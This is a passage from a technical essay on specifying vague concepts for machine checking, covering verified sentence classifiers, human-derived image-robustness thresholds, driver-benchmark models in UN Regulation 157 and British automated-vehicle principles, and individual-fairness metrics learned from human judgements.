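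Training on the boxes helps a great deal, especially for the robot questions. In the earlier experiments, simply adding rewordings to the training data lowered the share of medical boxes that Marabou could prove, from 61.57% to 38.22%. Using an embedding model with 2.7 billion parameters instead of 22 million didn't help either. Only about 25% of the medical boxes were proved, even after training on the boxes.

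Casadio and colleagues also looked for sentences of the wrong class inside proved boxes. They found some in at most 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes, or 0.09%, and in none of the medical ones, and concluded that the problem is real but not severe. That conclusion seems too reassuring, because only about 744 of the 3,400 boxes had a proof, so the rate among proved boxes is nearer 0.4%. More importantly, the search used only rewordings of sentences that began in the wrong class. If Vicuna rephrases a robot question so badly that it stops being one, the result counts towards coverage instead of error, and annotators judged at least a fifth of its rephrasings to be of this kind. The filter may have removed some of them, but it relies on the same embeddings whose accuracy is in doubt.

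For this application, a wrong sentence inside a box does little harm. For example, the search found "You a chump", and a chatbot that responds by disclosing that it is a machine has only given unnecessary information. Missed questions are more serious, and the proofs rule them out only inside the boxes. About 78% of the new robot rewordings and 29% of the medical ones fall outside. The proofs don't cover these, but the classifiers probably catch most of them, since they recognised 94% and 95% of the reworded questions in a separate test set.

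## Can measurements of human performance supply the thresholds?

Specifiers usually choose the radius of a ball around an image themselves. They could instead measure how much change people tolerate and use that as the limit. The specification would still compare numbers, so a program could check it, but the threshold would be based on evidence about human judgement. Researchers have done this for recognising cars in damaged photographs, and regulators have tried something similar for the "careful and competent" driver.

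### How much damage can a photograph take?

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect a vision system's either. They wanted to cover changes that people notice easily, such as frost or bad exposure, which local robustness leaves out because it considers only small changes to an image.

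The study started from a published checklist of 1,470 hazards in computer vision and kept the 954 that an alteration to a single image could represent. Of 50 alterations available in standard software, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary smoothly in strength. The study tested eight alterations.

The software's own settings are a poor measure of strength. Raising the brightness of a dark photograph can reveal a car, while the same setting can wash out the car in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change, Δv, between the original image x and the altered image x′:

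```
Δv(x, x′) = 0                  if the change is invisible or improves the image
Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′)     otherwise
```

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is a formula that estimates how good an altered image looks to people compared with the original. It gives 1 for a perfect copy and lower numbers for worse ones. Another formula determines whether the change is visible at all. Both use only the pixels, so once someone has set a limit on Δv, a program can determine which altered images the specification covers.

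### Accuracy and consistency

Correctness-preservation requires the system to be right at least as often on altered images as on the originals, for visual changes up to a limit t_c. Prediction-preservation requires that the system's answer change no more often than it would under a tiny alteration, for visual changes up to a limit t_p.

```
accuracy(f; Δv ≤ t_c)    ≥  accuracy(f; originals)
agreement(f; Δv ≤ t_p)   ≥  agreement(f; Δv ≤ ε)
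```

Here "agreement" is the share of altered images that get the same answer as their originals, and ε is the cutoff for the least-altered images. Hu and colleagues use these images as the baseline because comparing each original with itself would give perfect agreement, which may be an unattainable standard. The second requirement doesn't need correct labels, so engineers can apply it to unlabelled images.

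Both requirements concern averages over a distribution of images, like the bound on average error in the sentence-similarity example. A program can estimate these averages from a sample but can't prove the requirements image by image. Hu and colleagues call the requirements "machine-verifiable" in this looser sense.

Both requirements also compare the system only with itself. In a small example from the paper, the ResNet50 network is right about one of three original photographs and two of six brightened copies. Its accuracy is one third on both sets, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. A detector that answers "car" for every image also satisfies both requirements, provided the altered images contain the same share of cars as the originals. An engineer would have to add a minimum accuracy on the original images to rule out such a detector.

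### What people could see in a fifth of a second

The limits t_c and t_p come from an experiment with about 2,000 people recruited online. For each of the eight alterations, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of images, each with a photograph from the large standard collection ImageNet and an altered copy of it. Five people labelled every image, giving 80,000 answers. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise to interrupt further processing in the brain, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so "agreement" among people compares the answers of different people.

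The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point, t_c, at which people were significantly less accurate than on the originals. They found t_p in the same way, using agreement instead of accuracy. They call the range below each limit the human-tolerated range. They repeated the experiment for four alterations on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller and look blurry to people.

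| Alteration | ImageNet: t_c | ImageNet: t_p | CIFAR-10: t_c | CIFAR-10: t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| shifted colour values (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
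| colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(The paper's text gives slightly different ImageNet limits for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86.)

The two limits can be far apart. When the contrast changed, people's answers began to differ from those for the originals at 0.28, but their accuracy did not fall until 0.77. This can happen if the change corrects about as many mistakes as it causes, though the gap may also be due to chance in the sample.

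The limit t_c ranges from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for blur. It varies because Δv relies on VIF, which estimates image quality rather than exactly what matters for recognising a car. A photograph can lose nearly all of its quality while still plainly showing a car. Setting a separate limit for each alteration corrects for some of this mismatch, but each new alteration then needs its own experiment.

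Even so, the measured ranges are better than arbitrary ones. ImageNet-C, a standard test collection, applies each alteration at five preset strengths. Hu and colleagues found that it goes beyond the range humans tolerate for brightness, which makes it too strict as a specification, and stops short of that range for noise, blur and frost, which makes it too lenient.

### What the thresholds depend on

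The limit of 0.84 for frost applies to one task and one collection of images. On CIFAR-10, the limit for frost is 0.61. Hu and colleagues say that the data can be reused only for the same task, the same kind of alteration and images with the same characteristics, such as road scenes from one area taken with similar cameras. They also found that two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, gave much the same curves as the full set. This is only mild evidence that the limits apply to new photographs of the same kind, because both subsets came from the full set.

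Viewing time also matters. Hu and colleagues limited it to a fifth of a second to make the comparison with machines fair. A driver usually sees a car for much longer, and sees it move. Longer viewing would probably raise the limits, so a system that met the present ones could still miss cars that any driver would see.

The limit also depends on the size of the experiment, because it marks the point where a drop in accuracy becomes statistically detectable, and a larger experiment can detect smaller drops. With ten times as many participants, the limits would probably fall, even though human eyesight would be the same. A specifier could avoid this by using the experiment only to find where accuracy drops by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, but someone would first have to decide how large a drop matters.

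Finally, each limit describes an average. Frost with a visual change of 0.8 may leave most cars recognisable but completely cover a few. An image of a covered car is still within the range and still labelled "car", even though nobody could recognise the car in it.

### Thirteen models and no passes

To test a model, Hu and colleagues draw 200 batches of 50 original images, alter them within the human-tolerated range, and compare the model's accuracy before and after. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, average accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The model passes only if they can be 95% confident that the true drop is zero or less:

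```
0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145  >  0
```

The result is above zero, so the model does not pass. Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet50 doesn't satisfy the requirement, but the calculation supports only the weaker conclusion that they haven't shown that it does. To show with the same confidence that the requirement fails, the lower end of the range would also have to be above zero, and it isn't:

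```
0.0045 − 1.645 × 0.0061 = −0.0055  <  0
```

The same goes for prediction-preservation, where the drop was 0.0011 with a standard deviation of 0.0045.

The check was almost impossible to pass. With the same standard deviation, ResNet50 would have needed an accuracy of 100.5% on noisy images, about 0.0100 higher than on clean ones. Larger batches would reduce the standard deviation and make the check fairer to good models.

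None of the 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence. On ImageNet, the estimated drops in accuracy were only about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and several models slightly exceeded the target for prediction-preservation. On CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 0.8 to 8.0 points, and the larger ones are harder to attribute to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on images from the whole human-tolerated range might enable models to meet the requirements.

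They also use the results to rank the models. The model ranked first for accuracy under noise comes fifth of six for prediction-preservation, but the first and fifth models on that measure differ by only 0.0012, about a quarter of the standard deviation for ResNet50. The constant detector that labels everything "car" would pass this check, because its output never changes and so the standard deviation is zero.

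### Which collisions could a careful driver prevent?

Regulators use human performance as a threshold for a much broader judgement, whether a vehicle drives safely enough. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's help at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original version took effect in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties.

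The regulation requires such a system to be free of unreasonable risk, which an annex defines as a higher overall risk than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The system must also not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Another annex bases "preventable" on how a competent and careful human driver would perform in a simulation. Unlike the dictionary definitions of "pedestrian", which led only to more words, these definitions end in times, distances and speeds.

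One rule in the main text already has the form of a precondition and a postcondition. It concerns a cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. With v for the difference in speed in metres per second, it amounts to:

```
{ the other car is slower by v and keeps its speed,
  its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s,
  time to collision > v/12 + 0.35 s }
the system drives
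{ no collision }
```

The time to collision is the gap divided by v, the difference in speed between the two cars, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. If v is 10 m/s, the system must avoid a collision whenever the gap exceeds 11.8 metres. The gap shrinks by 3.5 metres during a delay of 0.35 seconds, then by 8.3 metres while the car brakes at 6 m/s² to match the other car's speed.

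The regulation says that "guidance can be taken" from two models of a human driver to decide more generally which collisions are preventable. A collision counts as preventable if the model avoids it in a simulation. Both models can only brake, not steer.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in when | the other car's centre is over 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | the sideways drift and the gap together indicate a risk |
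| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Brakes | hard, once a collision is less than 2 s away | in proportion to the risk |
| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s², after a build-up of 0.6 s | 4 m/s² for a developing risk, 6 m/s² for an imminent one |

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 90 km/h and a car in the next lane, travelling 10 m/s slower at 54 km/h, starts to move across. Under Model 1, the gap closes by 11.5 metres before braking starts, by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by 3.9 metres more before the speeds match. If the gap was more than about 21 metres when the other car left its normal position, the collision is preventable, and an automated system that collides should fail. If the gap was 20 metres, the collision is unpreventable and does not count against the system.

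That boundary depends on the reaction time. *Automated vehicles*, the Department for Transport's 2026 summary of responses to a British call for evidence, mentions a perception and response time of 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for human drivers. If Model 1 took 1.6 seconds to start braking instead of 1.15, the boundary would be 25.5 metres, and a collision from a gap of 23 metres would count as unpreventable instead of preventable.

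Model 2 uses fuzzy logic, with the degrees of truth that López and Montero put into specifications. It rates the risk of the situation between 0 and 1 and brakes in proportion. In the same example, with a gap of 70 metres, the risk is 0.53 and the model brakes at 0.53 × 4, or about 2.1 m/s². Model 1 wouldn't brake until the gap was down to 20 metres. As before, the final verdict has no degrees, because the simulated car either hits the other one or doesn't.

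### The two models against real drivers

The numbers in the models should describe careful and competent people. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for the values in Model 1, and that nobody had compared either model with what people do in real emergencies.

The researchers took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from the video. They then deleted the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed from that point, and let each model take over.

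Model 1 generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three of the 38 cases. If a regulator relied on it, those three collisions would count as unpreventable, although ordinary people had prevented them. Model 2 generally braked much earlier than the drivers. Olleja and colleagues conclude that Model 1 doesn't seem to behave like a competent and careful driver and that Model 2 seems overly careful.

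They suspect that Model 2 reacts too readily to small sideways movements, and its formula makes this plausible. In the example above, at a gap of 70 metres and with cars 4.5 metres long, the sideways check is satisfied if the other car would cross the sideways space between the cars in less than about 8 seconds. If that space is 1.6 metres wide, a drift of 20 centimetres per second is enough, which may well happen without the car leaving its lane.

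The researchers' sample contains only near-crashes, which by definition end without a collision. This may favour people in the comparison, but it can hardly explain why Model 1 had three crashes in 38 cases, because the 685 events from which the sample came included only three crashes. It matters more that the sample leaves out drivers who steered away or were distracted, and that it contains only cut-ins on fairly straight roads. No one established that the volunteers were careful and competent, either. If they were only average, Model 1's late braking is even more worrying, while Model 2's early braking may be closer to the legal standard.

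Model 1 is too weak as a specification, and Model 2 may be too strong. The regulation names both but does not specify which one prevails when they conflict.

### Britain chooses behaviours

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft for comment in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The document reports that a call for evidence drew 80 responses but produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

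A few respondents doubted that there could be one. According to the Department for Transport summary, they argued that the phrase is not an objective measure and means different things to different people. Some added that case law sets no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and by extension none for careful driving.

Members of the public disagreed about it too. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people attended workshops in Leicester, Stirling and a rural part of Norfolk. One participant wanted vehicles to be better than the top 5% of drivers, while another thought that half of all drivers were already careful and competent. Before the workshops, 38% of participants considered the phrase "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and afterwards 73% did. But the organisers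 had meanwhile shown them a chart that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average driver, which the researchers think may have increased support for the phrase.

Participants mostly described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space and staying calm, and rarely in terms of accident figures. The government followed this approach in its ten draft principles, which include obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle at all times, adapting to road and weather conditions, and behaving predictably.

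The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest given percentage of them. It decided against one because:

- proving it would take far more driving than small British trials can supply;
- accident rates differ between types of road, and local collision records are sometimes unreliable;
- collisions reveal a problem only after vehicles are on the road, and the government has to decide before.

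Suppose, for illustration, that careful drivers cause one serious injury every 10 million miles. A fleet that is exactly as safe has a 37% chance of driving 10 million miles without causing one, and a slightly worse fleet has nearly the same chance. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as those drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without causing a serious injury.

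Some companies have driven that far. The consultation cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. But those human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and accident records don't show how careful drivers alone would have done over the same miles.

The tenth principle partly identifies that subset. Under it, any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Researchers could sample this population, and an average rating also requires a population that can be sampled. The standard is lower than the one in the workshop report, which recommends criteria that only the very best drivers would meet. A sober, attentive and law-abiding driver can still be slow to notice a hazard.

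The government also assumes that if each vehicle shows the right behaviours, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The ten principles can't establish this, so the Act requires the government to monitor the vehicles after approval and report on them every year.

### Formulas, examiners and safety cases

A manufacturer and a regulator who run Model 1 on the same million simulated cut-ins will get the same verdict on each one. They can't check the third British principle this way, because somebody has to watch the vehicle, or read the evidence about it, and judge whether it took "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action".

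The formula is clear but covers only part of careful driving. Its figures are for a road with full grip. If rain halves the grip, so that Model 1 can brake at only 3.8 m/s², the boundary in the earlier example rises from 21 to about 26 metres. More collisions become unpreventable, so the standard becomes more lenient in bad weather. A careful driver would have slowed down before the other car moved, but the model treats the speed as a fixed input. The regulation does require the system to adapt its speed to the weather, but in a separate clause that contains no number.

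Some authorities prefer trained human judges to a formula. Britain's driving-test agency has worked with the vehicle certification agency to turn its examiners' framework for assessing people into a list of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for lane keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Using an existing test of people makes the standard more definite than the phrase alone, but a program still can't apply it, and two examiners may disagree about the same drive.

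A broader draft UN regulation would require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the Department for Transport consultation. Manufacturers would have to support this with a safety case (a structured argument with evidence), a safety management system and reports on vehicles in use, so the regulation would not rely on formulas or examiners alone. In June 2026 it was still awaiting adoption and was expected to enter into force in early 2027. The British principles were also still a draft, and the government intended to keep them aligned with the UN text.

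If the law keeps the phrase instead of replacing it with a formula, evidence can still show that a formula is wrong. Olleja and colleagues could conclude that Model 1 is not careful enough only because "careful" has a meaning independent of Model 1. If the regulation had defined a careful driver as one who reacts in 1.15 seconds and brakes at 7.6 m/s², Model 1 would have been careful by definition despite the three crashes, and the near-crash data could not have shown otherwise.

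## How can "similar people should be treated similarly" be made precise?

Like "careful", "fair" has an ordinary meaning that people can use to criticise any formula. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave an exact form to one part of that meaning, the principle that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly. Researchers now call this individual fairness. For a lender whose model f returns each applicant's chance of approval, it becomes:

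```
{ x and y are loan applicants }
p ← f(x)
q ← f(y)
{ |p − q| ≤ d(x, y) }
```

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two applicants, from 0 if they are alike for the purposes of the loan to 1 if they are as different as possible. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.1, and the model gives them chances of 0.70 and 0.55. The chances differ by 0.15, which is more than 0.1, so the model violates the condition. Raising the lower chance to 0.60 or lowering the higher one to 0.65 would remove the violation.

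The condition applies to chances of approval because applying it to definite yes-or-no answers would leave the lender almost no freedom. If eleven applicants are in a row, each at distance 0.1 from the next, their chances can rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, although some loans are then decided at random. With definite answers, neighbours must get the same answer, so the whole row must too.

A program that is given the distance d can check the condition for any pair of people, but d must contain the whole judgement about who resembles whom. Some college admissions offices, for example, add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. If d depends on the raw score, a disadvantaged student with 1,200 points differs from a student with 1,300 who is not disadvantaged. If d depends on the adjusted score and the adjustment is 100 points, the two are identical and must have the same chance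 of a place. The formula can be applied with either distance. Dwork and colleagues expected d to be only "society's current best approximation". They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and thought a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

A perfect distance between images would also have solved the classification task. Here d determines less, because it only limits how differently two people can be treated. Two advertisers can use the same measure of creditworthiness even if one wants people with good credit and the other wants people with poor credit. A lender that refuses everyone also satisfies the condition, just as a constant detector satisfied the invariances.

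### Asking people about pairs

A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, which is too many for anyone to score. Dwork and colleagues suggested asking experts about some pairs, but left open how many questions this would take. Later researchers looked for questions that people can answer more easily, or for ways to do without the distance metric d.

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field. The arbiter mostly judges whether applicant a is closer to b or to c, and only occasionally gives a numerical distance, which Ilvento expects people to find much harder. The procedure picks a reference applicant, r, and uses the comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from r. For 1,000 applicants, this takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. The arbiter then gives the distances from r of the first and last people in the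 sorted list. If these differ by more than a chosen error, the procedure splits the list in half and repeats this step for each half. Otherwise, it assigns the same distance to everyone in that part of the list.

The estimated distance between two applicants is the difference between their distances from the reference person r. If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.5 from r, the estimate is 0.2. The true distance can't be smaller, because going from r to y through x can't be shorter than going directly. A lender that respects the estimates therefore also respects d, apart from the rounding error. But two applicants who are both 0.3 from r get an estimate of 0, so the lender must treat them alike even though they may be as much as 0.6 apart. This makes the specification too strong. Using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the problem.

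*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) replaces the arbiter with a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't define it. In each round, the system assigns chances to a few applicants, and the regulator names every pair whose chances differ too much, without saying by how much. Suppose the system guesses that two applicants are at distance 0.2 and gives them chances of 0.70 and 0.50. It then learns whether the guess was too high from whether the regulator objects.

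The system needs d to be a Mahalanobis distance so that it can apply what it learns to new pairs. This is ordinary straight-line distance after a fixed reweighting and mixing of the applicants' features, so a finite table of weights determines it. The condition applies only within a round, so two identical applicants who apply in different rounds may get different chances. Gillen and colleagues allowed this because they did not want early mistakes to bind the system for ever.

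*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) has weaker requirements. The auditor reports only one unfair pair per round, even if there are several. The distance between people can be any symmetric, non-negative function, and it may change between rounds.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, don't try to recover a distance at all. They start from the observation that people can often recognise unfairness in a specific case without being able to define it. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final, the tennis player James Blake wrote that he had said worse without a penalty. In their framework, a stakeholder sees two people, A and B, and chooses one of four answers:

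- A and B must get the same treatment.
- A must get treatment at least as good as B's.
- B must get treatment at least as good as A's.
- There is no constraint.

An algorithm then searches for the most accurate model that keeps violations of these answers small, giving more weight to constraints that more stakeholders chose. The answers don't have to be consistent with one another and, unlike a distance, they can have a direction, as the income comparison for loans did.

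| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ilvento | a single arbiter, or several who always agree, with consistent and unchanging answers | no estimate exceeds the true distance by more than the chosen error |
| Gillen and colleagues | a Mahalanobis distance, rewards that depend linearly on the features, and a regulator who names every unfair pair | a limit on the number of violations above any given size, however long the system runs |
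| Bechavod and colleagues | an auditor who reports a pair whenever a violation exceeds a set tolerance | violations that grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds |
| Jung and colleagues | randomly chosen pairs, and a learning algorithm that can solve ordinary classification problems | nearly the best accuracy that the answers allow, and an average violation on new pairs close to that on the sample |

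Ilvento's guarantee covers the people the arbiter has considered. Extending it to new applicants requires assuming that a program can learn to recognise who is within a given distance of each reference person.

In the two online methods, the system treats real applicants unfairly while it learns. Under the square-root guarantee, a hundred times as many rounds may produce roughly ten times as many violations, so violations become rarer but may not stop. Bechavod and colleagues also prove that the system's accuracy approaches that of the most accurate model that would have been fair in every round. This guarantee is weak if the auditor's standards conflict, because the only model that was fair in every round may be one that treats everybody the same.

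### From every pair to most pairs

Individual fairness applies to every pair of people in the population, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method based on sampled pairs can guarantee it for all of them. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) explain why this is true even if the learner knows d completely. Suppose a model discriminates against a group that makes up one person in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of including nobody from that group, and the model can then look fair. A larger sample would probably reveal this group but could still miss a smaller one. If d were a formula, a verifier could in principle check all pairs without sampling, but d is usually unavailable.

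Rothblum and Yona also show that the strict condition can make an easy task infeasible. In their construction, a person's correct label depends on a single feature, so without the fairness condition there is nothing to learn. They define two versions of the distance. In the first, everybody is at distance 1 from everybody else, so the condition rules out nothing. In the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label. A model must treat the two alike, so it can do no better than random guessing. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient program can tell the two versions apart. An efficient learner that must never be unfair therefore can't beat random guessing in either version, even though a perfect model exists in the first. Rothblum and Yona admit that these distances are contrived. The result rules out an efficient method that works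 for every distance, but more natural distances may be easier.

Their remedy is to tolerate exceptions:

```
for random x and y:   Pr[ |f(x) − f(y)| > d(x, y) + γ ]  ≤  α
```

Here γ is a small extra allowance for each pair, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed it. This relaxed condition is called approximate metric-fairness. If the class of models is not too complex, a model that meets the condition on a large enough sample will very probably come close to meeting it in the whole population.

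However, it guarantees nothing to any particular person. With α = 0.01, Rothblum and Yona's result implies that at most 10% of people can be treated unfairly relative to more than 10% of the population. Every group much larger than α therefore has some protection, even if nobody thought to name it. Smaller groups may have none. Suppose a model treats 0.5% of the population, or 5,000 people in a million, unfairly compared with everyone else. The chance that a random pair contains exactly one of these people is 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or just under 0.01, so the model passes.

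Rothblum and Yona accept that this is a problem in some settings. It is especially awkward for individual fairness, which was attractive because it protected individuals as well as groups. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* relaxes the condition differently. Gillen and colleagues describe it as requiring that treatment be fair on average between groups specified in advance. This can protect a small group if it is one of those specified.

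### Judgements about defendants

Two studies collected human judgements about defendants in the COMPAS dataset, which is named after a tool that American judges use in bail decisions. The records describe people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and include whether they reoffended within two years.

Jung and colleagues showed each of 43 university students 50 random pairs of defendants and asked whether the two people in each pair should be treated equally. One pair was a 25-year-old white man with six prior offences and a 29-year-old African-American man with ten, both facing felony charges. The students received no guidance about fairness and did not learn who had reoffended. The researchers then trained a separate model for each student, making it as accurate as possible while respecting that student's answers.

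Enforcing the students' views reduced accuracy by widely varying amounts. Without any constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of the defendants, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. The model could become much fairer by some students' standards with hardly any extra errors, but for others the only way to reduce violations was to mix in coin flips. Accuracy tended to fall more for students who asked for more pairs to be treated equally (a correlation of about 0.69). But even among students with about 16 constraints, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points when the predicted chances for a pair were allowed to differ by up to 0.3.

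When the researchers pooled all 1,432 constraints, a model could keep the lowest error rate while violating the average constraint by about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. These figures describe the defendants in the training data, and the students were not people affected by COMPAS. The study also measured how much accuracy a model lost by following each student's view, not how often two students would agree about the same pair.

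In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) had every participant judge the same 200 defendants. The 20 participants in the final sample, who all said they had served on a jury, rated each defendant's likelihood of reoffending on a five-point scale and decided whether to grant bail. Their bail decisions matched what later happened 62.4% of the time.

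| Juror's own rating of reoffending | Bail granted, average | Strictest juror | Most lenient juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

The jurors were fairly consistent about low-risk defendants. But for those they rated "likely" to reoffend, one juror granted bail to nobody and another to almost everyone. So two jurors could agree completely about which defendants were similar in risk and still disagree about whether to grant them bail.

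The researchers used the risk ratings to learn a distance, counting two defendants as similar if they had similar ratings. They trained three standard methods on 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. To predict a defendant's rating, they averaged the ratings of the five nearest defendants under each learned distance. This worked only slightly better than straight-line distance between the defendants' features. The learned distances did clearly better at predicting which of two defendants was more similar to a third.

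A further test used the COMPAS tool's own scores in place of human ratings. Plain distance got 31% to 40% of such comparisons wrong, depending on how different the defendants' scores had to be, compared with 29% to 38% for the better learned distance. Most of these differences are smaller than the reported variation between runs, although Wang and colleagues call the margin large.

These distances may also not measure fairness, because a juror can think one defendant riskier than another and still believe that the two deserve the same treatment, for instance because police arrest people more readily in one defendant's neighbourhood. The study rewarded prediction by paying a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did. Jung and colleagues' question about equal treatment is closer to the judgement that d is supposed to represent.

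### Prejudice in the distance

A distance learned from people may contain their prejudices. If an arbiter unconsciously sees a black applicant as less similar to a successful white one than their finances justify, d will be too large for that pair. The formula will then permit unequal treatment, and a verifier would certify it as fair. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, raises this as one of four objections. The others are that similar treatment is not enough for fairness, that choosing d already requires moral judgement, and that for many tasks the relevant values can't be compared on one scale. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness and is best seen as one tool among several.

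Jung and colleagues mention a story that illustrates why similar treatment is not enough. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly during a campus protest, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. The lender that refuses everyone is fair in the same limited sense. When values share no scale, a stakeholder can choose "no constraint" and decline to compare two people, which a distance does not allow because it must assign every pair a number.

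Ilvento defines the arbiter as free of explicit bias, but an arbiter may still have implicit bias. To check for this, Ilvento proposes asking arbiters whether a sensitive feature, such as race, should affect a particular judgement. If they say no, other arbiters make that judgement with the feature removed or changed, and a different answer signals a problem. Ilvento calls this "by no means a complete solution". It can detect when arbiters react to an applicant's stated race, but it may miss when they react to a postcode or school that reveals it. Dwork and colleagues also warn about such hidden encodings.

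Another reply is to choose the judges more carefully, or to replace them. Ilvento suggests learning a separate distance from each arbiter and then merging them, so that removing one arbiter does not waste the work of the rest. Ilvento says arbiters who disagree strongly should discuss the case, and would be worried by a system in which they never disagreed. Ilvento leaves it to policy to decide who should be an arbiter and whether disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. Jung and colleagues would give the choice to the people affected by the decisions, such as prison inmates in the case of COMPAS.

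People can also test a proposed distance once it is built. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants see two defendants whom a similarity function rates as very similar and judge whether their outcomes are fair. For example, if the function ignores age, but participants think two defendants who differ only in age can fairly get different outcomes, age probably belongs in the function. This test checks d against people's views of fairness, so it can't correct a prejudice that the participants share.

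Dwork and colleagues' own answer is to make the metric public. Lenders and colleges already use measures of similarity, such as credit scores, and publishing them would let outsiders object to particular comparisons. This is a good reason to prefer a written d to an unstated one, even if both contain the same prejudice. Metric-free learning gives up this advantage. Bechavod and colleagues' method produces no distance to publish, only a record of the pairs that the auditor reported, and that record will not show any kind of unfairness the auditor overlooked.

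## Can a trained network serve as the definition?

Learning a distance from people's answers is one way to put their judgement into a formula. Another is to train a network g to recognise the concept itself, and to use g in the specification wherever the concept would have appeared. Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. Their car had to slow down for a stop sign, a requirement they thought nobody could express in pixels. With a stop-sign detector g, the requirement on the driving network f becomes:

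```
if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate
```

Both halves of the condition are now outputs of known functions, so a verifier can check it for every image x. But the verifier compares f with g, so the result is useful only to the extent that g is close to the human oracle O.

### Two networks in one triple

Xie and colleagues write such conditions in a language called NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), which extends the triples used so far to several networks:

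```
{ condition on x1, ..., xn }
y1 ← h1(x1)  and  ...  and  yn ← hn(xn)
{ condition on x1, ..., xn and y1, ..., yn }
```

Each h is either f or a specification network, and the same network may appear more than once. The stop-sign property gives both networks the same image:

```
{ x1 = x2 }
y1 ← f(x1)  and  y2 ← g(x2)
{ y2 = yes  ⇒  y1 = decelerate }
```

A specification network can also help with the precondition "x is an input the network will really meet". An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It usually does this well for images like those in its training set and badly for others, so Xie and colleagues take a small rebuilding error as a sign that x is realistic. With an autoencoder as g, any property P can be limited to such images:

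```
{ true }
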